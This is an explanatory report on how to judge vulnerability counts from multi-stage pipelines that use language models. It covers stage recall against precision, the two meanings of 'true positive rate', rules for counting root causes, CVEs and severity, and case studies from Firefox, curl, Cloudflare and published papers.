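# How reliable are vulnerability counts from multi-stage evaluation pipelines?

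## What a vulnerability pipeline does and what its count leaves out

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. This is roughly the glossary definition in *Software Vulnerability*, from NIST, the US standards agency. The CVE Program, which gives vulnerabilities their public identifiers, uses a stricter definition, reproduced in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, that requires exploiting the weakness to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker reads or alters something that should be out of reach, or stops the system from working.

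GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a clear example of a vulnerability in the chat application Rocket.Chat. In one type of deployment, the login code started a password check, did not wait for the result, and treated the unfinished check as a success. Anyone who could reach that service could log in as any user who had a password set, using any password. By contrast, some command-line tools exist only to run whatever script the user supplies. Injecting a command into such a tool may reveal a bug, but GitHub's researchers would not call it a vulnerability, because it gives the user no power that the tool did not already give.

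Security teams increasingly use pipelines to search for vulnerabilities. A language model reads the code and proposes suspected flaws, automated checks discard many of them, and people judge the rest. The team then publishes the number of flaws that passed every stage. That count excludes real vulnerabilities that the pipeline missed or discarded, and it doesn't show how many there were.

The gap matters more now that AI produces suspected flaws faster than people can check them. By November 2, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws that Anthropic's Claude AI models had reported, and Anthropic (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Evaluations of AI models have the same structure when an automated judge screens conversations for failures and people read only the transcripts it flags.

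### The three stages

Screening takes in source code and produces candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities that have not yet been checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), for instance, counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced. Most candidates may be wrong, and that can be deliberate. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tunes its system to over-report so that it misses less, which adds noise, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, and that tentative findings vastly outnumber solid ones.

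Verification automatically tests candidates and sorts them into survivors and rejects, which are candidates that a stage examined and discarded. *Build your own vulnerability harness*, by Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas, describes one such system at Cloudflare. Ordinary code first confirms that the files a candidate cites exist and that its proposed patch and test are well formed. A separate AI agent, which cannot add findings of its own, then tries to disprove the candidate. Each confirmed finding must also come with a working proof of concept, a small test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code, or the team treats the finding as fake.

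That last rule excludes many invalid findings, including exploits that work only because the agent edited the program first. But it may also exclude a real flaw that the agent cannot demonstrate, perhaps because it lacks the right machine to run the test on, so a rejection does not prove that a finding is false. Jones and colleagues partly address this by letting their agents request missing tools and by keeping a separate category for plausible findings that a person still needs to reproduce. A careful tally lists those findings as pending and does not count them as rejected.

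Experts review the candidates that survive the earlier stages and decide which to confirm. For Rocket.Chat, GitHub's researchers built a test installation, wrote their own attack code, logged in with an arbitrary password and read messages in a channel they had joined. Few findings are confirmed this directly, and a confirmed finding can still be wrong. Anthropic warns that a reviewing firm may have marked a finding true or false in error.

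GitHub has published figures for each stage of one such pipeline. A language model, told not to investigate yet, suggested 1,003 issues across more than 40 code repositories. A second task, starting afresh with different prompts, audited each suggestion against the source code and marked 139 as vulnerabilities. Merging duplicates left 91. The researchers could not reproduce 20 of those, set aside 52 as too minor, and kept 19.

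The final count was 19. GitHub's researchers had dropped 72 findings but judged only 20 of them false; the other 52 were below a severity threshold. Before any person looked, the audit had already rejected 864 suggestions. The researchers had worried that such a strict audit might reject most candidates and miss real issues, and they responded by showing serious vulnerabilities that it had passed. Those examples show that the audit accepts some real flaws, but not how many of the 864 rejected suggestions were real.

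### A pipeline with known contents

Suppose a body of code holds 200 real vulnerabilities and an all-knowing observer has the full list. The example is invented, though its proportions are not far from GitHub's. Screening yields 1,000 candidates, verification passes 130 of them, and the experts confirm 88. The observer also knows how many of the candidates at each stage are real.

| Stage | Candidates leaving the stage | Real ones among them | Real ones lost at the stage |
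|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Verification | 130 | 96 | 24 |
| Expert review | 88 | 84 | 12 |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Here it is 84 out of 88, or 95.5%. This matters to maintainers, the people who look after the software and must act on the reports, because each of the 4 false findings takes up their time.

Stage recall is the number of real vulnerabilities a stage passes on, divided by the number that reach it. Screening flags 120 of the 200 real vulnerabilities, a recall of 60%. Verification passes 96 of those 120 (80%), and the experts confirm 84 of those 96 (87.5%). End-to-end recall divides the number the experts confirm by all the real vulnerabilities in the code, which gives 84 out of 200, or 42%.

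A miss is a real vulnerability absent from the final count. The example pipeline has 116 misses, which gives a miss rate (one minus end-to-end recall) of 58%. Although 95.5% of its reports are correct, it leaves out more than half of the real vulnerabilities. Precision is calculated only from what the pipeline reports, so it would stay at 95.5% even if there were 1,000 misses.

A useless tool can easily get a perfect score on either measure alone. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, describes the two extremes in the documentation of its benchmark for vulnerability-finding tools. A tool that flags every line of code will catch every vulnerability, and one that reports nothing will never raise a false alarm.

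The confirmation share is the share of reviewed candidates that the reviewers accepted, here 88 of 130, or 67.7%. Publishers can compute it without knowing which candidates are real. It describes the list the reviewers received more than the list they approved. Even for the list they received, it is a little low, because 96 of the 130 candidates (73.8%) were real. The reviewers rejected 12 of the real ones and accepted 4 false ones, which brought the count to 88.

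### Two meanings of "true positive rate"

Published reports often give a "true positive rate", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In security, as in medicine and statistics, it normally means recall, which OWASP defines as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. OWASP's benchmark can measure recall because its makers built all 2,740 test cases in the current version and recorded which ones are real vulnerabilities.

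Some vulnerability reports instead use "true positive rate" to mean the confirmation share. Anthropic defines it as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), by the security company Semgrep, uses the term in much the same way. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings that two AI coding agents had reported in 11 open-source applications. Claude Code reported 59 findings of one class of flaw, in which a program lets users open other people's records. Of these, 13 were correct, which Semgrep gave as a true positive rate of 22%.

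That figure cannot be recall, because recall requires the number of real flaws that the agent failed to report, and Semgrep states in the same article that it could not measure false negatives accurately on real applications. Semgrep's "false positive rate" also departs from the usual meaning. It is the remaining 78%, whereas OWASP's false positive rate is the share of harmless test cases that a tool wrongly flags. Under OWASP's definitions, the two rates need not add up to 100%; its example pairs a true positive rate of 98% with a false positive rate of 5%. The following year, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) scored detection by precision and recall instead.

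In the invented example, the "true positive rate" is 42% by the usual definition and 67.7% by the other. Someone who mistook the second figure for the first would conclude that the pipeline had missed about a third of the vulnerabilities, when it had missed 58%. If the denominator is the number of reviewed findings, the figure is a confirmation share, regardless of its label.

### Where the misses are, and who can see them

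Of the 116 misses, screening never flagged 80, verification rejected 24, and the experts rejected 12. This breakdown matters for estimating the size of the loss because the three groups leave different traces.

Of the 36 real vulnerabilities that the pipeline discarded, 12 are among the 42 candidates that the experts turned down, and 24 are among the 870 that verification rejected. If the team has kept these 912 candidates, it could search them for the 36, about 4% of the total, though this would take work.

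The pipeline never generated candidates for the 80, so a team could re-examine every reject without finding any of them. In this example they make up more than two-thirds of all the misses. The figure is invented but plausible. Jones and colleagues report that a single run of their early auditing prompt found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and that the bugs it found tended to be the simpler ones.

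A full account of the pipeline gives three numbers: 1,000 candidates, 130 survivors and 88 confirmed findings. An outsider can calculate from these that the pipeline rejected 870 candidates and then 42 of the survivors, and that it confirmed about 68% of the survivors. Overall, 8.8% of candidates became confirmed findings. That percentage measures how much the pipeline discards, but it is little evidence of whether the pipeline was right to discard it. If the publisher gives only the final count of 88, an outsider can't calculate any of these figures.

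Judging the count's reliability requires the 200, the 120, the 96 and the 84, but even the team that runs the pipeline does not know these numbers without further work. Its engineers do not know which of the 870 rejects were real, and its experts, who accepted all 88 findings, cannot tell which 4 are false. Precision and recall are therefore both unknown, though precision is much easier to check because it only requires reviewing the 88 findings again.

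The visible numbers are consistent with very different levels of recall. Suppose everything in the example from screening onwards stays the same, and only the number of vulnerabilities that screening failed to flag changes. If screening flagged every real vulnerability, the code held 120 and end-to-end recall is 70%. If the code held 840, recall is 10%. In both cases, the outsider sees 1,000, 130 and 88, with a confirmation share of 67.7%.

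Jones and colleagues give no false-negative rate for Cloudflare's system because no list exists of every real bug in a codebase, and they call any claimed recall number "entirely speculative". This seems right for recall figures that rest on funnel counts alone, but it goes too far as a general claim. A team can re-examine a random sample of its rejects, or insert known flaws and see which ones the pipeline reports. Either method gives evidence about a specific part of what the pipeline misses. Cloudflare's engineers already collect some evidence of this sort by checking whether repeated runs over the same code keep finding new bugs. The repeated runs do find new bugs, so the earlier ones had missed some.

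## Deciding what counts as one vulnerability

Two experts can agree on every fact about a program and still count its vulnerabilities differently. They may disagree about whether two findings are the same flaw, how harmful a bug must be to count as a vulnerability, whether to count a flaw that someone else has already reported, and whose severity rating to use. The example avoided these questions by assuming that an all-knowing observer could list exactly 200 vulnerabilities. A team working with real code should settle them before it starts counting, because a recall figure means little if the number of vulnerabilities found and the number that exist are counted under different rules.

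### Crashes, root causes, patches and identifiers

Automated searches often start from a crash. Several crashes can come from the same mistake in the code, called the root cause, and one patch can remove several root causes.

In May 2026, the developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, received the results of a scan with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, posted the full report as *curl security review log* (2026) under the username bagder. One finding concerns a list of websites that several threads of a program can share. Code should lock the list before using it, so that two threads cannot change it at once. According to the report, four places in curl skip the lock, which can corrupt memory in two different ways. The model counted this as one finding, which fits a single missing precaution that one patch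 would fix, but it could also be counted as four faulty places or two kinds of crash.

The model was less consistent about a function that decides whether curl may reuse an existing SSH connection. It reported that the function's check of the user's key always passes and that the function ignores the settings for verifying the server. Because one rewrite would fix both, the model filed them together "to avoid count inflation". Its summary still lists five confirmed findings, although counting by patch would give four.

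A single finding can have more than one public identifier, so the 733 identifiers that Anthropic counts across all its findings do not represent 733 separate vulnerabilities. Its public dashboard lists one FreeBSD finding that has two CVEs and a title naming two flaws. Three findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, have four CVEs and three GitHub advisories between them.

The root cause is usually the best unit for estimating what a pipeline missed. The number of crashes depends on how long the search ran, the number of patches on how maintainers like to organize their work, and the number of identifiers on the policy of whoever assigns them. Counting root causes still requires judgment, since people can disagree about whether the same mistake in four places is one mistake or four. Evaluations of AI models involve the same choice, since the same dangerous answer to fifty rewordings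 of a question could count as fifty failures or one.

### Why Firefox 150 has several correct totals

In April 2026 Mozilla announced that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150. The advisory for that release (Mozilla, 2026) now has 43 entries, each with its own CVE, and credits only three of them to Claude. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek inferred from the small number of credits that many of the 271 were probably minor or did not qualify for a public CVE.

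That inference was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later reported that 180 of the 271 bugs were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Few CVEs were credited to Claude because Mozilla generally gives outside reports their own CVEs but groups bugs found by its own staff under shared ones. Three of these shared CVEs in Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. The three CVEs credited to Claude are not part of the 271. They cover bugs that Anthropic's researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier.

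The 316 include bugs from all of Mozilla's internal searches, which use Mythos, other AI models, manual inspection and fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail). If all 271 Mythos bugs are in the three groups, the other methods account for the remaining 45.

Mozilla's largest figure, 423, covers every security bug fixed in April's releases. It includes the 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found internally. Mozilla says the 111 divide roughly into thirds: Mythos bugs fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found with techniques such as fuzzing. The last two groups total about 74 bugs, enough to include the 45 in Firefox 150, so the figures are consistent even though they count different sets of bugs.

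| What someone might count | Total |
|---|---|
| CVEs credited to Claude in the Firefox 150 advisory | 3 |
| All CVEs in that advisory | 43 |
| High-severity bugs found with Mythos and fixed in Firefox 150 | 180 |
| All bugs found with Mythos and fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Bugs covered by the three grouped CVEs | 316 |
| All security bugs fixed in April's releases | 423 |

Even 271 understates what Mythos contributed that month, since adding a third of the 111 gives roughly 308. Of the 43 CVEs, 40 are for single bugs, so counting CVEs would give 43 fixes for a release that contained about 356. Mozilla also notes that some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs they find themselves. Such a company could fix the same 316 bugs without adding to its CVE total.

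### When a bug is a security flaw

This distinction had already made a large difference to the count in an earlier search of Firefox with Claude. The search led to more than 100 bug reports, but the headline number in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) was 22.

The curl project has the authority to assign CVEs for its own software. Stenberg explains in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that its developers grade security problems as low, medium, high or critical, but give no CVE to problems they consider "lower than LOW". In one case, curl could wrongly accept a website's certificate when the site's name began with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attack would need an unusual local setup. The developers fixed the bug and added tests, but assigned no CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes, and MITRE sided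 with curl in June 2026. A count of vulnerabilities would therefore leave out this bug, although nobody denied that it existed.

Stenberg's reasoning is partly about the work each CVE creates. He estimates that curl's library has around thirty billion installations, and every CVE sends security teams around the world to check and update them. That is a good reason to avoid unnecessary alerts, but it doesn't affect whether a flaw exists. A count of CVEs therefore partly reflects how much work the maintainers think a flaw justifies.

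The Mythos scan of curl shows how far a model's vulnerability count can differ from a maintainer's. The model listed five findings as "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability. It classed another as an ordinary bug and three as false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already covers. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck cites this result in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) as a reason for caution about Anthropic's figures.

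The model had applied its own verification standard before using the word "confirmed". It had to trace the dangerous data to an outside source, look for earlier checks that would stop it, rule out protection from the data's type, show that the code could run, and state a concrete consequence. These checks all concern what the code does, so they did not settle whether curl commits to preventing that behavior.

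Running the code did not settle which findings counted as vulnerabilities either. The model had reproduced two of its five findings in working tests, but the one that survived was a finding it had verified only by reading the source. That finding became curl's *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026), rated low severity. The flaw could make curl reuse an encrypted connection that had the wrong security settings.

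The scan also described about twenty bugs that the model did not call vulnerabilities, with very few false positives among them. The model was good at finding defects in curl but poor at judging which of them were security flaws, so someone who looked only at the five "confirmed" findings would conclude that it was usually wrong.

A larger batch of reports in November 2026 followed the same pattern. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

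| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

In the November batch, 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, but 91% identified a real problem in the code. Either figure could be reported as the scanner's accuracy. The 11% is also hard to compare with earlier results, because curl had raised its threshold for rating a problem as low severity. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The higher threshold probably explains some of that increase.

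Mozilla, by contrast, usually rates a bug without building an exploit to test whether an attacker could use it. If an automated tool reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla presumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort and rates the bug high-severity. This saves time and makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug as harmless. Mozilla's security total also includes low-severity bugs such as safe crashes, which it describes as "annoying but far from causing user harm". Curl would probably call many of those ordinary bugs. The counts of 271 for Firefox and 5 for curl are therefore weak evidence of which program is safer or how well the models searched each one.

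### Duplicates and flaws that were already known

A pipeline may report the same flaw twice, or report one that somebody else has already found. These reports aren't false, but counting them as new discoveries inflates the total. Duplicates can be common, as they were in GitHub's pipeline.

The "true positive rate" that Anthropic publishes includes confirmed bugs that someone had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address. The affected code might be hard to reach, or the project might never have committed to resisting that kind of attack. Anthropic includes these findings because the firms give their verdicts before maintainers see the reports, so the maintainers' decisions are not yet known. The rate is a sensible measure of whether the model describes real defects, but not of how many new vulnerabilities it found.

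Suppose a firm confirms all ten findings in a batch. Three of them describe the same flaw, so there are eight distinct flaws. An outsider had already reported one of the eight, and the maintainers decline to fix another. The confirmation share is 100%, but the batch contains only six new flaws that the maintainers intend to fix.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported three totals that were lower than in October: all findings reported to maintainers, findings acknowledged by maintainers, and findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers directly, without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic says it stopped counting the many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. The total for all findings reported to maintainers is now 5,087.

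The number of acknowledged findings fell, so maintainers had responded to some reports that Anthropic later removed. A maintainer's response is therefore weak evidence that a finding is distinct. Two other totals also fell, but the total for findings reported after an outside firm's review did not. The firms may have caught more of the duplicates, but new reports could also have offset any removals. A team can also make the opposite error by treating two different flaws as one, which planted vulnerabilities can expose.

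VulnCheck had questioned the totals before this correction. In September 2026, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn ones and 2 marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger. He argued that there was reason to doubt Anthropic's "true positive rate", then 91.4%, because withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. Under the definitions Anthropic published in November, it may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because it duplicated a known issue, or because an edit to the details produced a new entry. Only the first reason implies a false positive. The number of fixes is also a poor measure of validity, because maintainers need time to write them. But Garrity was right that the ledger was hard to reconcile with the headline totals. The ledger marked only two duplicates in September, and by November Anthropic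 had found enough to revise three of its totals.

Garrity also found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's patch total should exclude such cases because it is meant to include only patches that landed after Anthropic reported the flaw. A total of new discoveries is harder to define because Anthropic may have found a flaw before the patch and reported it afterward. The team must decide whether to use the date of discovery or the date of the report.

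Recall is measured against the real vulnerabilities that the pipeline could have found. These include any flaw present in the version of the code it examined, even if someone else already knew about it. A team may therefore need a separate total for new discoveries.

### Severity, and who assigns it

Many reports count only vulnerabilities above some severity level, so the choice of rater can change the total even when everyone agrees on which flaws exist. Anthropic's ledger can record three severity ratings: Claude's, the outside firm's and the maintainer's. Anthropic compares the firms' ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings. Adding up the cells of that comparison gives these totals.

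| Severity | Claude's rating | Outside firms' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 189 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,222 |
| Medium | 404 | 402 |
| Low | 34 | 55 |

The firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88.0% of cases. Claude's rating was higher for 169 findings and lower for 56. The effect on a headline count depends on the severity threshold. Using the firms' ratings reduces the number of critical findings by 37%, but the number rated high or critical only falls from 1,430 to 1,411, because most of the downgrades were from critical to high. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before choosing their own, this could have increased the agreement.

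Two vendors found larger gaps. One of them, the software supply chain company Echo, compared severity ratings for 27 Mythos findings that had CVEs, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos had rated 8 of them critical, 15 high and 4 medium. The maintainers and independent scorers rated 1 critical, 16 high, 8 medium and 2 low. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and Mythos had rated 13 of those too high.

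Echo's starting figure of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects matches what Anthropic published on May 22, 2026. In June, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings in the ledger and noted that all of them had CVEs. Echo therefore seems to have used every finding whose details were then public, so it is unlikely to have chosen them selectively. The 27 may still be unrepresentative, because flaws that maintainers fix within weeks may differ from the rest.

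The downgrades often depended on what access an attacker would already need. For Temporal, a system for running workflows, Mythos described an attacker who could control other users' workflows and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker must already control a part of the system that holds a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's November list also shows it as low. For a flaw in the storage system MinIO, Mythos's rating was critical, an outside firm's was high, and the maintainers' was medium, because the attack requires an existing administrator credential and only allows reading.

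VulnCheck compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' on the findings that both had rated. Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He does not say how many findings this covers, and Anthropic's dashboard has no summary of maintainers' ratings to compare it with. The group seems unusual, because the dashboard shows that Claude rated only 77% of the 1,868 firm-reviewed findings high or critical. It would therefore be a mistake to apply VulnCheck's ratio to every finding.

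The gap between the two raters is still informative because both judged the same flaws. Anthropic says that maintainers use project-specific rules that Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw, and that the firms take this context into account. The MinIO case and VulnCheck's figures suggest that the firms do so only partly. Echo and VulnCheck, like Anthropic, have a commercial interest in the subject, so it helps that the two vendors' results support the same conclusion. But those results are not fully independent, because both vendors used Anthropic's published findings.

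Maintainers usually know their software best, but they do not rate severity on a common scale. Mozilla makes no technical distinction between high and critical, and reserves critical for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. The lack of critical ratings among the 271 bugs therefore does not show that they were mild. Curl's developers consider how difficult an attack would be. Stenberg describes a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, which they rated high rather than critical because the attack required so many conditions. They also cannot know how each application uses their library, so a user with an unusual setup may have good reason to rate a flaw differently.

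### A counting rule to write down in advance

A team could adopt the following rule before its first scan and publish it beside the count.

1. One vulnerability is one root cause. Crashes, affected functions and public identifiers that trace back to the same mistake do not add to the total. The same mistake in several places within one component counts once.
2. A root cause counts as a vulnerability if it breaks a protection that the project's security policy promises. The maintainers decide. Until they answer, the finding stays on a separate line with the expert reviewers' verdict. Ordinary bugs and "won't fix" findings each have their own line.
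3. The main total includes every distinct vulnerability in the version scanned. A second total, for new discoveries, leaves out any flaw that someone else had reported or fixed before the pipeline first recorded it.
4. Severity is the maintainer's rating. If there is none, the team uses the outside reviewer's rating and labels it. The model's rating stays in the records but does not determine the headline.
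5. When the team merges duplicates, it keeps every original record, the date and a link to the finding that remains. Repeated discoveries can later help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found.
6. If the team changes the rule, it recalculates the earlier totals or marks the break.

The team must apply the same rule to any list of known or planted flaws it uses to measure recall. For curl's November batch, the rule would give five vulnerabilities, all low severity, with 36 ordinary bugs listed separately and four rejected findings. A reader who prefers to count every real defect could add the vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs to get 41.

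## Tracing how real vulnerabilities are lost from stage to stage

Once a team has decided what counts as one vulnerability, it can follow each real one through the pipeline and see where it drops out. The invented pipeline with 200 real vulnerabilities reported 84 of them. Its end-to-end recall is the product of its three stage recalls:

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.42

The formula works because each stage's recall is calculated only on the vulnerabilities that the previous stage passed on. Written as counts, the product is 120/200 × 96/120 × 84/96, which cancels to 84/200. This holds whether or not the stages tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. Verification's 80% recall applies only to the 120 vulnerabilities that reached it, and doesn't measure how it would have treated the 80 that screening missed.

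No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. Even if verification and expert review had never rejected a real vulnerability, recall would still have been 60%, because those stages only filter the candidates they receive. The only way to recover a vulnerability that screening missed is to add new candidates to the pipeline. Jones and colleagues describe how Cloudflare does this with an agent that looks for thinly searched parts of the code and orders new searches there. The agent runs late in the process, but it raises recall because it adds more screening.

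The simple product also assumes that every candidate takes the same route. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, built by Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, whose first module compares code with a database of known vulnerable functions. Anything this module flags skips the later modules. In the version that scans open-source code, the remaining functions must get past both a filter and a panel of AI agents. If the first module's recall is M and the conditional recalls of the filter and the panel are F and P, the total recall is M + (1 − M) × F × P. With invented values of 30%, 80% and 80%, that is about 75%, whereas multiplying all three would give 19%.

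### A scanner followed by a language model

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real vulnerabilities were lost at two stages. The researchers prepared 200 test cases, 87 vulnerable and 113 harmless, on two deliberately insecure training websites. Burp Suite Professional, a commercial web scanner, flagged 91 cases. For each flagged case, the system resent the web request and gave the response to a language model, GLM-4, which classified the flaw as real or a false alarm.

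| Point in the pipeline | Real flaws left | False findings left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the scanner | 70 | 21 | 80.5% | 76.9% |
| After GLM-4, basic prompt | 48 | 11 | 55.2% | 81.4% |
| After GLM-4, detailed prompt | 54 | 11 | 62.1% | 83.1% |

With the detailed prompt, GLM-4 passed 54 of the 70 real flaws it received, or 77.1%, and 0.805 × 0.771 gives the 62.1%. It discarded 16 real flaws while removing 10 false findings. Someone who saw only the final reports would notice the six-point rise in precision but not the lost flaws. The detailed prompt's advantage over the basic one may be due to chance, since the researchers' test gave p = 0.26.

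Of the 16 lost flaws, 13 were SQL injections, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. A real injection and harmless input containing a fragment of SQL can both trigger a database error message, and the two look much alike in the response. GLM-4 kept all 36 command-injection and file-inclusion flaws that Burp had found.

The researchers repeated the test with a second scanner, ZAP. It found 55 of the 87 real flaws, and verification kept 48 of them. Recall was therefore 55.2%, the same as with Burp and the basic prompt, but ZAP missed more flaws than Burp and the model discarded fewer. All seven flaws that the model rejected were command injections whose output did not appear in the response. A verifier's conditional recall therefore depends on which flaws it receives and what evidence comes with them, as well as on the verifier itself.

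Grouping candidates too early can add to the losses. Burp normally merges related requests into a single alert, so rejecting an alert discards every request in it, including any that revealed real flaws. When the models judged whole alerts, they removed at most 9 of the 21 false findings, and the best configuration that removed 9 kept only 45 real flaws. A team that merges apparent duplicates before verification takes the same risk.

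### Why separately measured recalls can mislead

A team may know how well each stage does on a benchmark but not how the stages do in sequence. Multiplying the stages' pass rates gives the correct combined rate if the stages fail independently, meaning that whether a real vulnerability passes one stage is unrelated to whether it passes the other. For example, if two stages are tested separately on the same 100 real vulnerabilities and each passes 80, the combined rate under independence is 64%.

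Without that assumption, the share of flaws that pass both stages could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Each stage rejects 20 of the 100 flaws. If both reject the same 20, the other 80 get through. If they reject entirely different flaws, they reject 40 in total and 60 get through.

The same reasoning works for any two recalls, *a* and *b*. The flaws that pass both stages cannot outnumber those that pass the stricter one, so the upper bound is the smaller of *a* and *b*. The stages miss shares of 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, and the total loss is greatest when they miss different flaws. The lower bound is therefore *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. For three stages, it is *a* + *b* + *c* − 2. Three stages with separate recalls of 80% could have an end-to-end recall from 40% to 80%, whereas multiplying the recalls gives 51.2%.

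Even these bounds assume that a stage judges a flaw the same way in the pipeline as in the separate test, and GLM-4 did not. When Sun and colleagues used it alone as a detector, it flagged all 87 real flaws, along with 96 of the 113 harmless cases. With 100% recall for GLM-4 and 80.5% for the scanner, both bounds equal 80.5%, so the pipeline's recall should have been 80.5% too. It was 55% to 62%. As a verifier, GLM-4 had a different task and different evidence, and it rejected candidates much more readily. The safest way to measure a stage's recall is therefore to test it within the pipeline, on the candidates that reach it.

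### What makes stages fail on the same flaws

Some flaws are harder than others, which is enough to make failures overlap. Suppose 50 of the 100 vulnerabilities are easy and always pass both stages. Each stage passes 60% of the 50 hard ones, so its overall recall is 80%. The first stage passes 30 hard flaws, and the second passes 18 of those. With the 50 easy ones, the total is 68, compared with the 64 expected from multiplying the two recalls. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues study this problem for software testing in general in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. The benefit of combining techniques there depends on how their failures are related.

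*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports test samples that every model failed, including cases where models confused weak cryptography with hard-coded credentials. Even the specialized security models that the paper argues for failed on these samples.

Using the same model at two stages probably increases the overlap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. When the same model did two reviews in fresh sessions, about 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both. When two different models did the reviews, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Different models are still not fully independent, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on a multiple-choice leaderboard, they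 chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

A mistake can also pass from one stage to the next through the prompt. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to audit, along with notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These notes lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, relative to true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A second stage that reads the first stage's reasoning may therefore inherit its misses. Checking each note in a separate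 step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance.

A shared standard of proof has a similar effect. If screening looks for crashes and verification requires a reproducible crash, both will miss flaws that are hard to trigger, so their losses overlap and end-to-end recall moves toward the upper bound. But screening might instead use a model that is good at finding logic errors, such as the Rocket.Chat login flaw, which let attackers in without crashing anything. A verifier that requires a crash would then reject the flaws that screening is best at finding, and recall would move toward the lower bound.

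Missing the same flaws therefore raises recall when a candidate must pass two filters in sequence, but lowers it when two searches run side by side and the team keeps whatever either finds. Two searches that each have 80% recall will together find 80% of the flaws if they miss the same ones, and 100% if they have no misses in common.

Cloudflare finds candidates with one model and validates them with another, which should help to catch the first model's false findings. But the second model cannot recover vulnerabilities that the first model missed, and it may reject real ones that the first model found. To reduce misses, the second model should also do some of the searching. In Song's experiment, one review by each of two models found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Part of that gain may have come from the second model being stronger, since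 the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the second model alone.

### Adding another filter

Suppose the invented pipeline gains a fourth stage, which removes the 4 false findings that the experts had accepted but also discards 14 of the 84 real ones. The final count falls from 88 to 70. The reports show the rise in precision from 95.5% to 100%, but not the fall in end-to-end recall from 42% to 35%.

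Filters vary widely in how many real vulnerabilities they discard. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to filter alerts from conventional code scanners. The scanners had flagged 98.3% of the harmless cases in OWASP's benchmark. The best agent cut that to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%.

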